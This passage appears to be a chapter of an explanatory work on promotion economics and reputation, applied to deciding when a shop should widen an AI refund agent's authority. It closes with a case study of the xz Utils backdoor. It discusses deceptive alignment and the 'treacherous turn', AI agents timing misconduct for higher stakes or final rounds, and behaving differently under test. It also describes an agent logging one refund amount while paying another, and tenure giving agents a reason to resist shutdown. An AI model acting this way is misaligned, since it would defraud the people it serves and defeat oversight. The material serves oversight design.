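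Organizations promote people who do their jobs well. Anyone who also does the new job well becomes a candidate for the next promotion, so people stop rising only when they reach a job they do badly, and they usually stay there. In one of Peter and Hull's examples, a good teacher becomes a good assistant principal and then a poor principal, because he can handle parents and teachers but not the school board. Peter was a professor of education, and their book grew out of his hobby of writing satire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Laurence Peter Dies; Theorized on Incompetents*. The book contained stories rather than data, but economists later tested the idea.

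### Good sellers who became worse managers

The largest test of the Peter principle is in sales. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) follows 38,843 sales workers, 1,553 of whom became managers, at 131 US firms between 2005 and 2011. It uses records from a company whose software calculates sales commissions.

A sales manager's job is to help other people sell, so Benson and colleagues measured how much each manager changed subordinates' sales. They could not simply compare teams, because good sellers tend to get good teams when they become managers. Instead, they compared each worker's sales under one manager with the same worker's sales under others:

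log of monthly sales = worker + manager + firm and month + length of service

The "manager" term is the manager's value added. A manager gets no credit for inheriting a strong team or for taking over when the whole firm is doing well.

Workers who sold twice as much as otherwise similar colleagues were 32% more likely to become managers in any given month. But among those who became managers, having sold twice as much before promotion was associated with a 6.1% fall in each subordinate's sales. For a typical team of five, that adds up to almost a third of one worker's sales. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Benson, Li and Shue (2018) used a larger sample of 214 firms and found a fall of 7.5%.

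The 6.1% figure is only just distinguishable from chance, and earlier sales explained less than 2% of the variation in managers' value added. The figure could also be misleading, because nobody knows how the workers who stayed in sales would have performed as managers. A firm that promotes a weak seller has probably seen other strengths in that person, so the weak sellers who became managers may have been unusually promising.

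To correct for this, Benson and colleagues looked at people who became managers only because their firm happened to be promoting many people that month. These borderline cases show the lowest standard the firm would accept. When the borderline manager came from the top third in sales, subordinates sold about 40% less than under the firm's average manager. When the manager came from the bottom third, subordinates sold about 85% more, although that estimate is very imprecise. Firms apparently accepted less managerial talent from people who sold a lot.

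Benson and colleagues then estimated that subordinates' sales would be about 30% higher if firms promoted the team member with the best predicted managerial performance. Even the average team member who was passed over would have done about 12% better as a manager than the person promoted. These predictions come from a statistical model and ignore any effect the change would have on the people competing for promotion.

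That effect could be large. After a teammate was promoted, workers who had outsold that teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be with the firm a year later than similar workers whom the teammate had outsold. Firms may therefore promote top sellers partly to keep everyone else selling. The data fit this explanation, since firms that paid more of their wages as commission gave sales less weight in promotions. So did firms with larger teams, where a bad manager does more harm.

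Workers who had shared more of their sales with colleagues also tended to become better managers, but firms were less likely to promote them. This finding is weaker, because it lost statistical significance in the comparison of borderline cases. It still suggests that the shop should search its log for work that resembles the next job. The refund agent's handling of the few customers with suspicious histories is probably a better guide to how well it would close accounts than its overall accuracy is.

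### Why the winner usually disappoints

People can do worse after a promotion even if the employer chose the right person. In *The Peter Principle*, Lazear (2003) imagines a firm that promotes everyone who tosses three heads in a row. One person in eight succeeds. When the firm asks those people to do it again, seven out of eight fail, although nobody has lost any ability.

Real performance mixes skill with luck. Somebody who beats a high standard has usually had some of both, and the luck does not carry over to the next period. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the new job also needs somewhat different skills, the expected advantage shrinks again:

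expected lead in the new job = observed lead × s × r

Here s is the share of the variation in records that comes from lasting skill, and r is the correlation between skill in the old job and skill in the new one. Suppose that skill and luck contribute equally to that variation, so s is 0.5, and a candidate's record is two units above average. The candidate's skill in the old job is probably about one unit above average. If r is also 0.5, the candidate's expected skill in the new job is only half a unit above average.

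A longer probation raises s, because luck averages out over more cases, but it doesn't change r. After a million $50 refunds, the shop would know almost exactly how good its agent is at $50 refunds, but a two-unit lead would still shrink to one unit in the new job.

Lazear advises firms to raise the standard for promotion. In his example, the harder job suits only people whose ability is at least 2 units above average. The firm should require a record of about 4 if luck varies as much as skill, but a record just above 2 is enough if luck varies only a tenth as much.

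Raising the standard for promotion stops working when the two jobs differ too much. With r at 0.5, the firm in Lazear's example would have to require a record of 8, which about one candidate in 130 million would reach, even though one in 44 has the skill the new job needs. The firm could find those people only by testing candidates on the new job.

Lazear thinks firms mostly get promotions right, and cites the rarity of demotions as evidence. Probation in the US federal government gives a reason to doubt this, since supervisors kept employees they would not have hired again. In Lazear's main model, the best performers lose some of their lead after promotion through regression to the mean, but they remain the best candidates. Benson and colleagues found that the best sellers made worse managers than weaker sellers did. Regression to the mean can't fully explain that result, which suggests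 a real difference between the jobs.

### Choosing the best of 20 models

A shop that compares many AI models and picks the one with the best record will see regression to the mean. Suppose it tests 20 models on 200 refund complaints each. Their true accuracy averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. With only 200 complaints per model, measured accuracy also varies by chance around true accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points.

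| Complaints per model | Winner's expected score in the test | Winner's expected true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95.4% | 92.6% |
| 2,000 | 93.9% | 93.5% |

With 200 complaints, the shop should expect the winner's accuracy to drop by almost three points as soon as it starts work, even if nothing about the model or the complaints changes. The winner is still a better choice than a model picked at random. The shop can get an unbiased estimate of the winner's accuracy by testing it on complaints that weren't used to choose it.

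The same effect makes it harder to tell whether an agent's conduct changed after promotion. An agent promoted after 3,000 clean cases has a recorded failure rate of zero, which can only stay the same or rise. Before concluding that the agent has become careless, the shop should compare the new cases with earlier ones that were not used in the promotion decision.

### Would random promotion be better?

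In *The Peter Principle Revisited* (2009), Pluchino, Rapisarda and Garofalo simulated an organization with 160 positions on six levels. Each employee had an age and a competence score from 1 to 10. Employees left at 60 or if their score fell below 4, and someone from the level below filled each vacancy. Pluchino and colleagues tried three promotion rules under two assumptions about skill and measured the change in the organization's efficiency.

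| Whom the organization promotes | Skill carries over to the new job | Skill in the new job is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| The best | +9% | −10% |
| The worst | −5% | +12% |
| Someone at random | +2% | +1% |

If skill in the two jobs is unrelated, promoting the best person takes them out of a job they do well, and their performance in the new one is random. Promoting the worst person leaves the good ones where they are. Pluchino and colleagues conclude that an organization that doesn't know whether skill carries over should promote at random, or alternate between the best and the worst.

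Few organizations should follow this advice, because the result depends on jobs having nothing in common. The simulation also assumes that employees never learn a new job, return to an old one or resent losing a promotion to the worst performer. *The Peter Principle Revisited* (Rajguru, Churchill and Graham, 2025) relaxed some of these assumptions in a simulation of 100,000 employees with four separate skills. Promoting the best did the most damage when the required skills changed sharply between levels. But the organization usually performed worse with random promotion than with promotion on merit. Training people after promotion reduced the damage, as did returning them to their old jobs if their performance fell by at least 5%.

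Their model shows how a strong record in one job can hide a poor match for a higher one. In the version with sharp changes, the lowest job is 90% technical work and 10% soft skills, while the third level needs no technical skill. Someone with a perfect technical score and 0.5 on everything else would perform at 0.95 in the lowest job, 0.75 at the second level and 0.5 at the third. In the version with gradual changes, the same person would perform at about 0.83 at the third level.

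### How a promotion changes the cases

In machine learning, a change in the kind of cases a system handles is called distribution shift. It can happen by accident, and may have when hospitals began using Epic's sepsis tool. Promoting an agent is a deliberate way of causing it. Once the refund limit rises to $500, the agent decides on refunds for laptops as well as socks, and people who wouldn't have lied to get $50 may lie to get $500.

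Letting the agent close customers' accounts changes its task more than raising its refund limit does. The agent decides on a refund by comparing one complaint with one order and a written policy. To judge whether a customer is abusing the returns policy, it has to interpret perhaps two years of purchases, and an honest customer who buys shoes in three sizes and returns two pairs can look much like a cheat.

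Suppose one customer in 200 abuses the policy, and the agent recognizes 95% of abusers and wrongly accuses 2% of honest customers. That accuracy would be good for refunds. But if the agent reviews 10,000 customers, it will correctly close about 48 accounts and wrongly close 199. About four out of five closures would be mistakes, because honest customers far outnumber abusers.

An AI model that does one office task well may not do another well. Rabanser and colleagues found that some current models coped with sloppy instructions in customer service but not on research questions. A company that had tested such a model only on customer service would not have noticed this weakness. A manager may expect the model's ability to carry over because people who are good at one office task are often fairly good at another.

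The shop can measure how closely the two jobs are related. If it has tested 20 models on refunds, it can test the same 20 on account decisions and calculate the correlation. A high correlation would justify giving some weight to a new model's refund record. For the agent the shop already uses, its own results on account decisions are more useful than any correlation.

### A promotion that leaves the old job filled

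A sales firm may have good reasons to promote its best seller even if someone else would manage better, but those reasons don't apply to the shop. Its refund agent isn't working towards a promotion in the way a seller is, and the other models won't resign if the shop passes them over. The vendor may want the agent promoted, since a wider role can mean a larger contract, but the shop can pay the vendor a bonus for accurate refunds instead of letting the agent close accounts.

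Promoting an AI agent also doesn't remove it from its old job. The firms in the sales study lost a top seller each time they promoted one, and in Pluchino and colleagues' simulation, promoting the worst performer worked partly because the best ones stayed in their jobs. The shop can keep its refund agent on refunds and give the account decisions to a copy, to a different model or to nobody.

The most important advantage is that the shop can try the agent in the higher job before promoting it. An employer can do this with people only in limited ways, for instance by letting a seller run the team while the manager is on vacation. The shop can give a copy of its agent thousands of real customer histories and record which accounts it would close, while staff still make the actual decisions.

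A random sample would be inefficient, because 3,000 customers would include only about 15 abusers. The shop should instead collect, say, 300 histories that staff consider clear abuse and 3,000 that they consider honest. If the agent wrongly closes none of the 3,000 honest accounts, the shop can be 95% confident that it would wrongly close fewer than one honest account in 1,000. If it recognizes 285 of the 300 abusers, its true detection rate is probably between 92% and 97%. At ten minutes per history, staff would need 550 hours to prepare the trial, which is a lot for a small shop but little compared with losing hundreds of good customers.

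Staff should judge the histories before they see the agent's answers, or they may just agree with it. Old decisions are a poor substitute for fresh judgments, because if staff closed an account last year, nobody can observe whether that customer would have kept abusing the policy. Benson and colleagues had a similar problem with workers who never became managers. The shop can learn more by leaving some doubtful accounts open, with a low refund limit, and seeing what those customers do.

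### What a trial run cannot reproduce

A trial in which the agent's decisions have no effect tests its judgment but doesn't show how people would respond to those decisions. If the agent really closes a customer's account, the customer may send proof of innocence, complain in public or open a new account under a relative's name. None of this happens during a trial, so the shop can't see whether the agent would reconsider when it should. The agent may also behave differently if it can tell that its decisions don't count.

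The trial can't show how the agent would handle fraudsters who have learned to fool it. Fraudsters try out stories and repeat the ones that work, and as long as staff decide on the $500 refunds, they are learning to fool the staff. The trial also can't show whether the clerks will keep checking once the agent is making real decisions and is usually right.

The shop therefore needs a stage in which the agent's decisions have real but limited consequences. It could let the agent block refunds on an account for a week while a member of staff decides whether to close the account. An honest customer blocked by mistake would face a delay instead of losing the account. If the shop starts with a randomly chosen 5% of customers, it can compare their complaints, appeals and later purchases with everyone else's. It should keep checking after a good first month, because by the sixth month fraudsters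 will have had time to learn which stories the agent believes.

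## Whether incentives keep an agent honest after promotion

An agent that can do the higher job may still behave worse after promotion, as the Italian bank's new staff did when their job protection began. Economists have long studied what keeps people honest and hard-working when nobody can check everything they do. Most of their answers rely on future rewards, because people who expect to gain from a good reputation have a reason to protect it. The refund agent draws no salary and will never retire, so the shop has to work out which of these answers still apply.

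### Effort while talent is unknown

In 1980 the economist Eugene Fama argued that the labor market disciplines managers even when their own firm does not, because a manager who performs badly this year will earn less in later years, whoever the employer is. People work well now because others will judge their future worth by present results, a motive economists call career concerns. Bengt Holmström modeled the idea mathematically, in work best known in its 1999 version, and found that the market does discipline managers, but at the wrong times.

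In the model, a worker's yearly output is a simple sum:

output = talent + effort + noise

At first, neither the worker nor employers know exactly how talented the worker is, and employers observe only output. Each year they pay what they expect the worker to produce. Extra effort raises output, and employers attribute part of the increase to talent, so later wages rise. Employers know that newcomers try hard and allow for it, so their estimates of talent are right on average. But a newcomer who relaxed would look less talented than he is, so he keeps trying.

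Suppose a career lasts ten years, and the uncertainty about a newcomer's talent is as large as the yearly noise. One extra unit of output in the first year raises the second year's wage by 1/2, the third year's by 1/3, and so on down to 1/10 in the last year, for a total of 1.93. The table gives the corresponding totals for extra output in later years.

| Year of the extra output | Extra pay over the rest of the career |
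|---|---|
| 1 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.65 |
| 9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0 |

The extra unit is worth 1 to the employer, so this worker tries harder than is efficient in the first three years and not hard enough from the fourth year on.

The reward shrinks partly because fewer years remain and partly because employers already know the worker well, so each new result changes their opinion less. The second effect would occur even in an endless career. If the worker valued each year's pay at 90% of the previous year's, the reward would fall from 1.56 in the first year to about 0.15 in the fiftieth. Holmström found that effort can last if talent keeps changing, since employers then never finish learning about it. Heinsalu's *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) corrects some of the mathematics but leaves the results qualitatively the same.

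The model applies better to effort than to honesty. After years of good results, a slightly lazy month looks like bad luck and does little harm to a reputation. A proven theft would still ruin that reputation, so anyone considering theft has to weigh its whole value against a single gain.

### Pay for people about to leave

In the tenth year of the table, extra effort earns nothing. This is an end-game effect, in which an agent behaves less well because it has little future left to lose.

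*Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) proposes a remedy based on a worker's total incentive, which combines career concerns with explicit pay for results. Young workers need less explicit pay for results because their careers already motivate them. Bonuses should depend more on performance as retirement approaches. For example, if a clerk is leaving in June, the shop could hold back part of the final pay until someone has reviewed the last month's refunds.

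Gibbons and Murphy found support for their prediction in how chief executives' pay moved with their companies' share prices. This doesn't prove the theory, because other models predict the same pattern without career concerns. For example, when a company has only a few years left to spread out an executive's reward, each year's pay has to respond more strongly to performance.

### Reputations built to be spent

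Two papers from 1982, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and the other by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained why somebody might build a false reputation. A chain with stores in 20 towns, for example, might face a possible rival in each town, one after another. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it would not fight the last rival, because there would be no later rivals to deter. The other rivals can work this out, so fighting the 19th is pointless too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier rival. But if the rivals see a small chance that the owner would fight at any price, an ordinary owner can gain by fighting the early rivals and passing for that kind of person, at least until the end is near.

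*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) applies similar reasoning to trust between people whose motives are uncertain. One person receives advice from another, who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy gives accurate advice on minor decisions so that the other person keeps listening, then lies once a decision is important enough. The theory explains why reputation can support long-term dealings without binding contracts, and when someone gains more by exploiting a good reputation than by preserving it.

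Starting small limits the damage a dishonest partner can do. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models partners who are unsure of each other and let the stakes of their relationship grow. In Watson's later *Starting Small and Commitment*, good partners can cooperate this way however pessimistic they are at first, and good and bad partners can quickly be told apart. One reason, according to a research summary on the grants database Grantome, is that someone who would not benefit from long-term cooperation may cheat early, while little is at stake. The summary's example is arms reduction, where countries usually agree on a few issues first because a country that kept to a huge agreement would suffer badly if the other side cheated.

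A principal may also start with small stakes to keep a bad agent behaving well for longer. *Gradualism in a principal-agent interaction* (Baghirov, 2021) studies a three-period game in which the agent is probably bad, like a dubious contractor on a three-year public project. The principal does best by raising the stakes at a pace that keeps a bad agent indifferent between cheating now and protecting its reputation. In online experiments, principals earned more when the stakes started small than when they were equal in every period.

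Whether a principal should try to keep a bad agent behaving well for a while or expose it early depends on the work. Two years of good road building are valuable even if the contractor cheats in the third. But the principal should prefer early exposure if the agent could do irreversible damage when it finally cheats.

Experiments also show that building trust in small steps can reduce combined earnings. In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) let some participants choose between no, low, medium and high trust, while others could choose only none or high. In their basic game, a participant earned 24 points by trusting nobody. High trust earned 56 if the partner was honest and 0 if not, while low trust earned 32 or 20. Across four pairs of games, the gradual version raised the two players' combined earnings only where betrayal was a serious risk and the gains from trust were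 relatively small. Elsewhere it made no difference or reduced them, because most people would have trusted fully anyway.

In theory, though, the person deciding whether to trust is never worse off for having the extra options. Trustworthy partners lose out because they wait longer for full trust. The shop has little reason to mind if its agent waits, so this objection to small steps is weaker for software than for employees or borrowers.

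Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson found in *Building rational cooperation on their own* that pairs playing twice earned most with about one third of the stakes in the first round and two thirds in the second. Players who could choose the split moved towards this one, and they gained more from it than players who were assigned it. But the result depends on many people being willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Someone who cares only about the gain would see the doubled stakes as a reason to wait until the second round to defect.

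### How fast the stakes can rise

Suppose an agent can abuse its position once, for a gain equal to the stakes at its present level, and then loses the position. If it behaves well, it has a 90% chance of reaching the next level. It therefore waits if:

0.9 × next level's stakes > present stakes

Waiting has the higher expected gain whenever the stakes rise by a factor of more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. If the limit rises from $50 to $500, waiting offers an expected $450 instead of $50. Waiting is also better if the limit doubles each time, as tianpan.co suggests, because each wait multiplies the expected gain by 1.8.

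With steps of 10%, waiting for the next step would reduce an opportunist's expected gain by 1%, so it would do best to cheat at $50. But the shop would need 25 steps to reach $500, or 75,000 clean cases at 3,000 per step. An honest agent with the same 90% chance at each step would have only a 7% chance of passing all 25.

The shop can better discourage an agent from waiting until promotion to cheat by limiting the total it can take before somebody stops it. That total may differ from the limit on one refund. If the payment software caps total refunds at $2,000 a day and staff check them every morning, an opportunistic agent can take at most $2,000, whether its limit per refund is $50 or $500. Raising the limit then doesn't increase what it can gain, although four false refunds of $500 may be easier to hide than 40 of $50.

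The shop can also keep its promotion plans out of the agent's instructions and memory. An agent that sees only a 10% chance of reaching the next level has no reason to wait even for a tenfold increase.

This toy model leaves out the benefits of honest work. Opportunists at the top level have nothing more to wait for, so they all cheat. A well-paid employee often would not. If he has a 90% chance of keeping his job each year, he can expect ten years' pay in total, including this year's. A theft has to be worth more than that to leave him better off, assuming he would earn nothing if he lost the job and does not discount future pay.

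The model also assumes that the shop discovers every abuse. If the shop discovers few, an opportunist can steal at $50 and still be promoted, so it has no reason to wait, but its theft also goes unnoticed. Some agents may also have aims that small thefts would not advance.

### What an AI agent stands to lose

The refund agent has no wage or career to lose, so most of what deters an employee from misconduct doesn't apply to it. The shop can replace the agent, but the prospect of replacement deters misconduct only if the agent acts to avoid it. Good conduct also does little to keep a version in use, because vendors retire even well-behaved versions when better ones appear.

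Even if an agent is indifferent to its record, the shop can still use that record to choose a better agent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) distinguishes this use of reputation, to inform employers, from its use to discipline agents. It also describes an ongoing debate about whether AI agents take advantage of weak supervision as people do. They might do so because of flaws in their training, or to save computing costs.

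Training partly replaces incentives. Developers reward some conduct and penalize other conduct, and the resulting tendencies remain in the weights after the rewards stop. Promotion does not remove these tendencies, so they can be more durable than the effect of a bonus. But training reinforces whatever conduct earned the reward, including conduct that only looked good to the graders. Customers select further by buying the versions with the best records, which favors honest versions only if the records reveal dishonesty.

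The developer or vendor has money and a reputation to lose. But a good reputation also increases the temptation to cheat, because it brings in more business and so more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026) model this trade-off in *Tempting the Agent*, where an agent or whoever controls it compares the income from staying honest with a single large gain followed by a restart from a worse position. Reputation deters misconduct less when a new identity is easy to get and a good record is quick to rebuild.

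Suppose a small vendor earns $1,000 a month from its refund agent, and starting again under a new name would cost it $2,000 and a year's profit. Misconduct then costs the vendor $14,000, so it is profitable if the vendor can take more than that. If the vendor has also left a $20,000 deposit that the shop may keep after proven misconduct, the threshold rises to $34,000. Gatta and colleagues point out that deposits make honest business more expensive too. A lasting legal identity works even better, because the owner still faces lawsuits and lost contracts after moving on to its next product.

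### Models that defect in the last round

AI models sometimes act as if the end of a relationship mattered, even though they don't earn wages or grow old. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play games including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, a player earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did, but both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. The instructions gave the number of rounds.

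| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round nine and then stopped completely. People typically cooperate 10–20% of the time in the final round of such games. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for the Claude models, but concedes that they may just not tend to reason backward from the end of the game.

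*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) used another set of games, in which each round had a known chance of being the last. When that chance rose from 10% to 25%, a Gemini model became less willing to cooperate again after a betrayal, while OpenAI's model became more willing. At 75%, the Gemini model always defected.

These models were playing a famous game for points and may have repeated what they had read about it. The results also don't carry over from one model version to the next. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash.

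The shop can test its agent for an end-game effect by running the same staged complaints with and without a note that another model will take over tomorrow. If the agent behaves differently, the shop should not tell it such dates. These include the date each promotion lapses unless the owner renews it, because an agent that knows this date knows when it has least to lose.

### Waiting for enough power

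In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most dangerous kind of waiting, which he called the treacherous turn. He argued that if an AI system has different aims from the people in charge and understands its situation, it can foresee that showing those aims would lead people to retrain it or shut it down. Such a system, called deceptively aligned, therefore behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real aims only once nobody can stop it.

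Bostrom adds that the record may look best just before the turn. In his scenario, smarter systems have fewer accidents for years, and people conclude that smarter systems are safer. The trend reverses when a system becomes clever enough to see the advantage of waiting.

This agent is harder to expose than Sobel's enemy or the opportunist in the toy model. If its aims require control over far more than a shop's refunds, a $50 theft is worthless to it, and steps of 10% will not tempt it to cheat early. It could also wait without memory, because copies with the same weights could each judge separately that it is too early to cheat.

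In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they see many advantages for the defenders. Developers can examine the inside of a model, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place several layers of defense around the model. Companies also have financial controls that don't depend on the model's honesty.

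Narayanan and Kapoor classify catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. They compare it to an asteroid whose path astronomers have not yet measured precisely. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that the uncertainty about AI is more like the uncertainty about nuclear war, which is unlikely to go away with more measurement.

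Much of the disagreement is about whether detection will keep up with concealment. Bostrom imagines a system far more intelligent than its overseers, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual conception of such a system incoherent. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, which makes the engineering problem harder, though researchers can sometimes catch the difference. The two sides are closer on promotion than they seem, because the defenses that Narayanan and Kapoor list against deception are mostly inspections and outside controls, which a long clean record could not replace.

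The logic of waiting does not require superintelligence either, since a human contributor spent years earning trust before planting the xz Utils backdoor.

### Budgets, bonuses and tenure for agents

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) proposes giving AI agents something to lose. It describes a system for assistants that keep the same identity and memory for months. Each agent receives a base budget of computing resources for its work and earns a bonus of more resources when somebody verifies a success. A tenure reserve is released only after the agent has stayed for a minimum number of reviews. The agent can also gain authority in steps, from reading files to spending money. Even at the top level, a person must approve each payment, so the refund agent could never earn the right to make payments alone.

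Su tested part of the idea on two real models with 60 office tasks. Telling the model that its bonus and continued employment depended on success had no detectable effect. It solved 87% of the tasks with this message and 90% without it. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, checking the answers and allowing a second attempt raised success from 90% to 100%, at almost five times the cost. These changes gave the system more capability and a chance to correct mistakes rather than a stronger motive. No agent received a bonus or built up tenure, so the experiment did not test the full proposal.

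Su also ran a simulation in which the agents were programmed to respond to incentives. Even then, removing tenure changed the return on computing costs by only 0.1%, and changing the size of bonuses had no detectable effect. Fixing the agent's authority at a middle level reduced the return by 48%, mainly because the agent could no longer carry out complex tasks. This shows that access helps agents get work done, but it is not evidence that the prospect of promotion makes them more honest.

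The theory explains why tenure made so little difference. An agent that responds to rewards will make an effort without any future if:

bonus × chance of verification × gain in success rate ≥ cost of effort

If effort costs 1 unit, raises the success rate by 20 percentage points, and staff verify half of the successes, a bonus of 10 units is enough. Su writes that when verification is imperfect, no bonus can sustain effort from an agent without a future, but this is inconsistent with the formula. Better checking also reduces the bonus required, so the shop may gain more from improving its reviews than from promising the agent a long career.

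Tenure could even do harm. Su warns that an agent with a valuable future has a reason to resist being shut down, and that a capable one might learn to protect its position. The proposal's safeguards include random checks, low initial authority and easy resets. But the system also shows the agent its tenure, level and next review date, the information an opportunistic agent would need to time its misconduct.

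The shop would do better to put the bonus and the deposit into its contract with the vendor, whose owners can gain or lose money. It could pay the bonus only for refunds that still look correct after three months, so that a good score on the day of the decision is not enough.

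## Records built in order to be exploited: the xz Utils backdoor

Someone using the name Jia Tan did useful work on the compression software xz Utils for more than two years, rose to co-maintainer, and then used that position to plant a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers. This is the behavior that the theory of waiting for higher stakes predicts. Nearly 30,000 packages in Debian and Ubuntu, two popular versions of the Linux operating system, use xz, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026).

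### Promotion among strangers

Anyone can read an open-source project's code and propose changes to it. A newcomer starts by sending patches, small changes that a maintainer checks before accepting. A newcomer who has sent enough good patches may be given commit rights by the maintainers, and can then change the code without asking. A few people also get release rights, which let them build and publish the packages that users install.

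Maintainers usually base these promotions on public work. In *Welcoming Ghostty Subsystem Maintainers*, Hashimoto announced the first eight promotions at Ghostty, a program for typing commands. All eight had taken part in a private trial that lasted almost two years, and he praised the trial's members for their contributions and for being kind and helpful. Projects rarely ask for a passport or a reference from a former employer. This gives talented strangers a fair chance, and volunteers who run a project in their spare time could hardly check more. But maintainers then have to rely on the record of patches for everything they want to know about a contributor, including whether the contributor is a real person.

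### Two years of useful work

The dates below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 29, 2021 | Jia Tan sends a first, harmless patch |
| February 7, 2022 | Lasse Collin, who maintains xz alone, adds Tan's work to the code |
| April to June 2022 | Accounts named Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens complain about slow progress and urge Collin to hand over the project |
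| June 29, 2022 | Collin writes that Tan is practically a co-maintainer |
| December 30, 2022 | Tan adds changes directly, which shows that the account has commit rights |
| March 18, 2023 | Tan builds a release for the first time |
| February 23–24, 2024 | Tan hides the backdoor in test files and publishes version 5.6.0 |
| March 9, 2024 | Tan publishes version 5.6.1 with a revised backdoor |
| March 28–29, 2024 | Andres Freund reports the backdoor to Linux distributors, then to the public |

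Kumar first complained that one of Tan's patches was taking too long, although Collin had already accepted four others. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens expressed sympathy and suggested that he hand part of the project to someone else. Many of the email addresses that sent such messages never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in stolen data, so they were probably fakes. If so, the people demanding a new maintainer were working with Tan, the candidate for the job.

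Przymus and Durieux (2025) examined the project's code history, messages and discussions in *Wolves in the Repository*. Only eight of Tan's commits, or recorded changes to the code, contained malicious code, all from 2024. Most of the account's contributions were documentation and translations, which are easy to produce and attract little scrutiny. Tan also reviewed other people's code competently, announced releases and answered users' questions more actively than Collin did.

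### Why release rights mattered

The backdoor had two parts. The first was a program that Tan hid in the public code, disguised as damaged files for testing whether xz handles bad data. These files did nothing by themselves. The second was a script that extracted the program and built it into xz. Tan put this script only in the release package.

Release packages normally contain some files that are not in the public code, so an extra script was not suspicious. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that anyone who downloaded the package got the backdoor, but would have found nothing wrong in the public code. With commit rights alone, Tan would have had to put the script where other developers could read it.

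The target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to remote servers. OpenSSH doesn't use xz, but Debian and several other distributors modify it in a way that also loads part of xz. On such a server, anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands without logging in.

The shop could create the same gap between what reviewers see and what takes effect. The refund agent might write "$40, lost parcel" in the log that clerks read, but separately instruct the payment software to pay $400. A clerk could check every log entry and still miss the discrepancy. The shop can close this gap by having the payment software take the amount from the entry the clerk approved.

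### What the record showed and what it lacked

Tan gradually took over the channels for reporting problems. In March 2023, the account redirected bug reports from Google's automatic testing service to itself, and in July it switched off part of that testing for a feature that the backdoor later used. It also set up the project's page on GitHub, a site where developers share code, with Tan's email address as the contact. In January 2024, it moved the project's website to a page it controlled.

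Each of these steps has an innocent explanation, and Przymus and Durieux concede that an enthusiastic volunteer might take all of them. An organization can still respond to the pattern without accusing anyone. For example, the refund agent should not handle complaints about itself, however good its record is.

Three things that an ordinary employer would want were missing:

- **Identity.** Nobody in the project is known to have established who Tan was. A check would have raised the cost of the attack, though a well-funded attacker could probably have supplied a false identity or hired a real person.
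- **Outside references.** *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts more than 500 patches by Tan in several projects. These were evidence of skill, but nobody who had met Tan vouched for the account.
- **A second reviewer for releases.** Tan could build and publish a package without anyone else comparing it with the public code.

A second reviewer is not always enough. In February 2024, a subtle typing error in a change disabled a security feature of xz. The project's history lists Collin as the person who added the change, so he may have looked at it and missed the error. An attacker with a second false account could also approve his own work. Independent rebuilding is harder to get past, because a computer compares the files and the check doesn't depend on trusting the author.

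More years of good patches would not have exposed Tan, just as more clean $50 refunds don't expose an opportunist who is waiting for larger sums. Spot checks would not have exposed Tan before 2024 either, because there were no malicious commits to find. Reviewers who examined a random tenth of all Tan's commits would have had a 57% chance of picking at least one of the eight malicious ones, but they would also have needed to recognize a damaged test file as an attack. They would have missed the script, which was not in the commits.

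### Half a second

Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test version of Debian were using a lot of processing power, and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting problems in xz. He was not reviewing xz or its maintainers at the time. He measured a failed login at 0.3 seconds with the old version of xz and 0.8 seconds with the new one (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). He first suspected Debian's package, then traced the fault to xz itself.

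The memory errors had already appeared on March 4. Tan committed a fake fix on March 8 and quietly changed the hidden files that were causing the errors on March 9. Other developers had little reason to doubt the maintainer's explanation. An agent with a long good record would get the same benefit of the doubt, so someone other than the agent should investigate anomalies in its work.

Tan may also have been in a hurry. On February 29, a developer of systemd, the component that connected OpenSSH to xz, proposed a change that would have broken the connection. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont speculates that Tan knew the change was coming and acted sooner. Freund might not have noticed a backdoor that ran faster and had fewer faults.

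The shop can look for such anomalies in places the agent's record doesn't cover. If the log lists 300 refunds for returned laptops but the warehouse received only 260, something is wrong, even if every log entry looks correct.

### What changed after the attack

The releases had reached only test versions of the main Linux distributions, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. TechTarget reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency told users to return to an earlier version such as 5.4.6, but that version also dated from after Tan took over the releases. Collin had to examine almost three years of Tan's contributions to find out which were safe. Besides the damage it does directly, a proven betrayal therefore casts doubt on all the earlier work that people accepted on trust.

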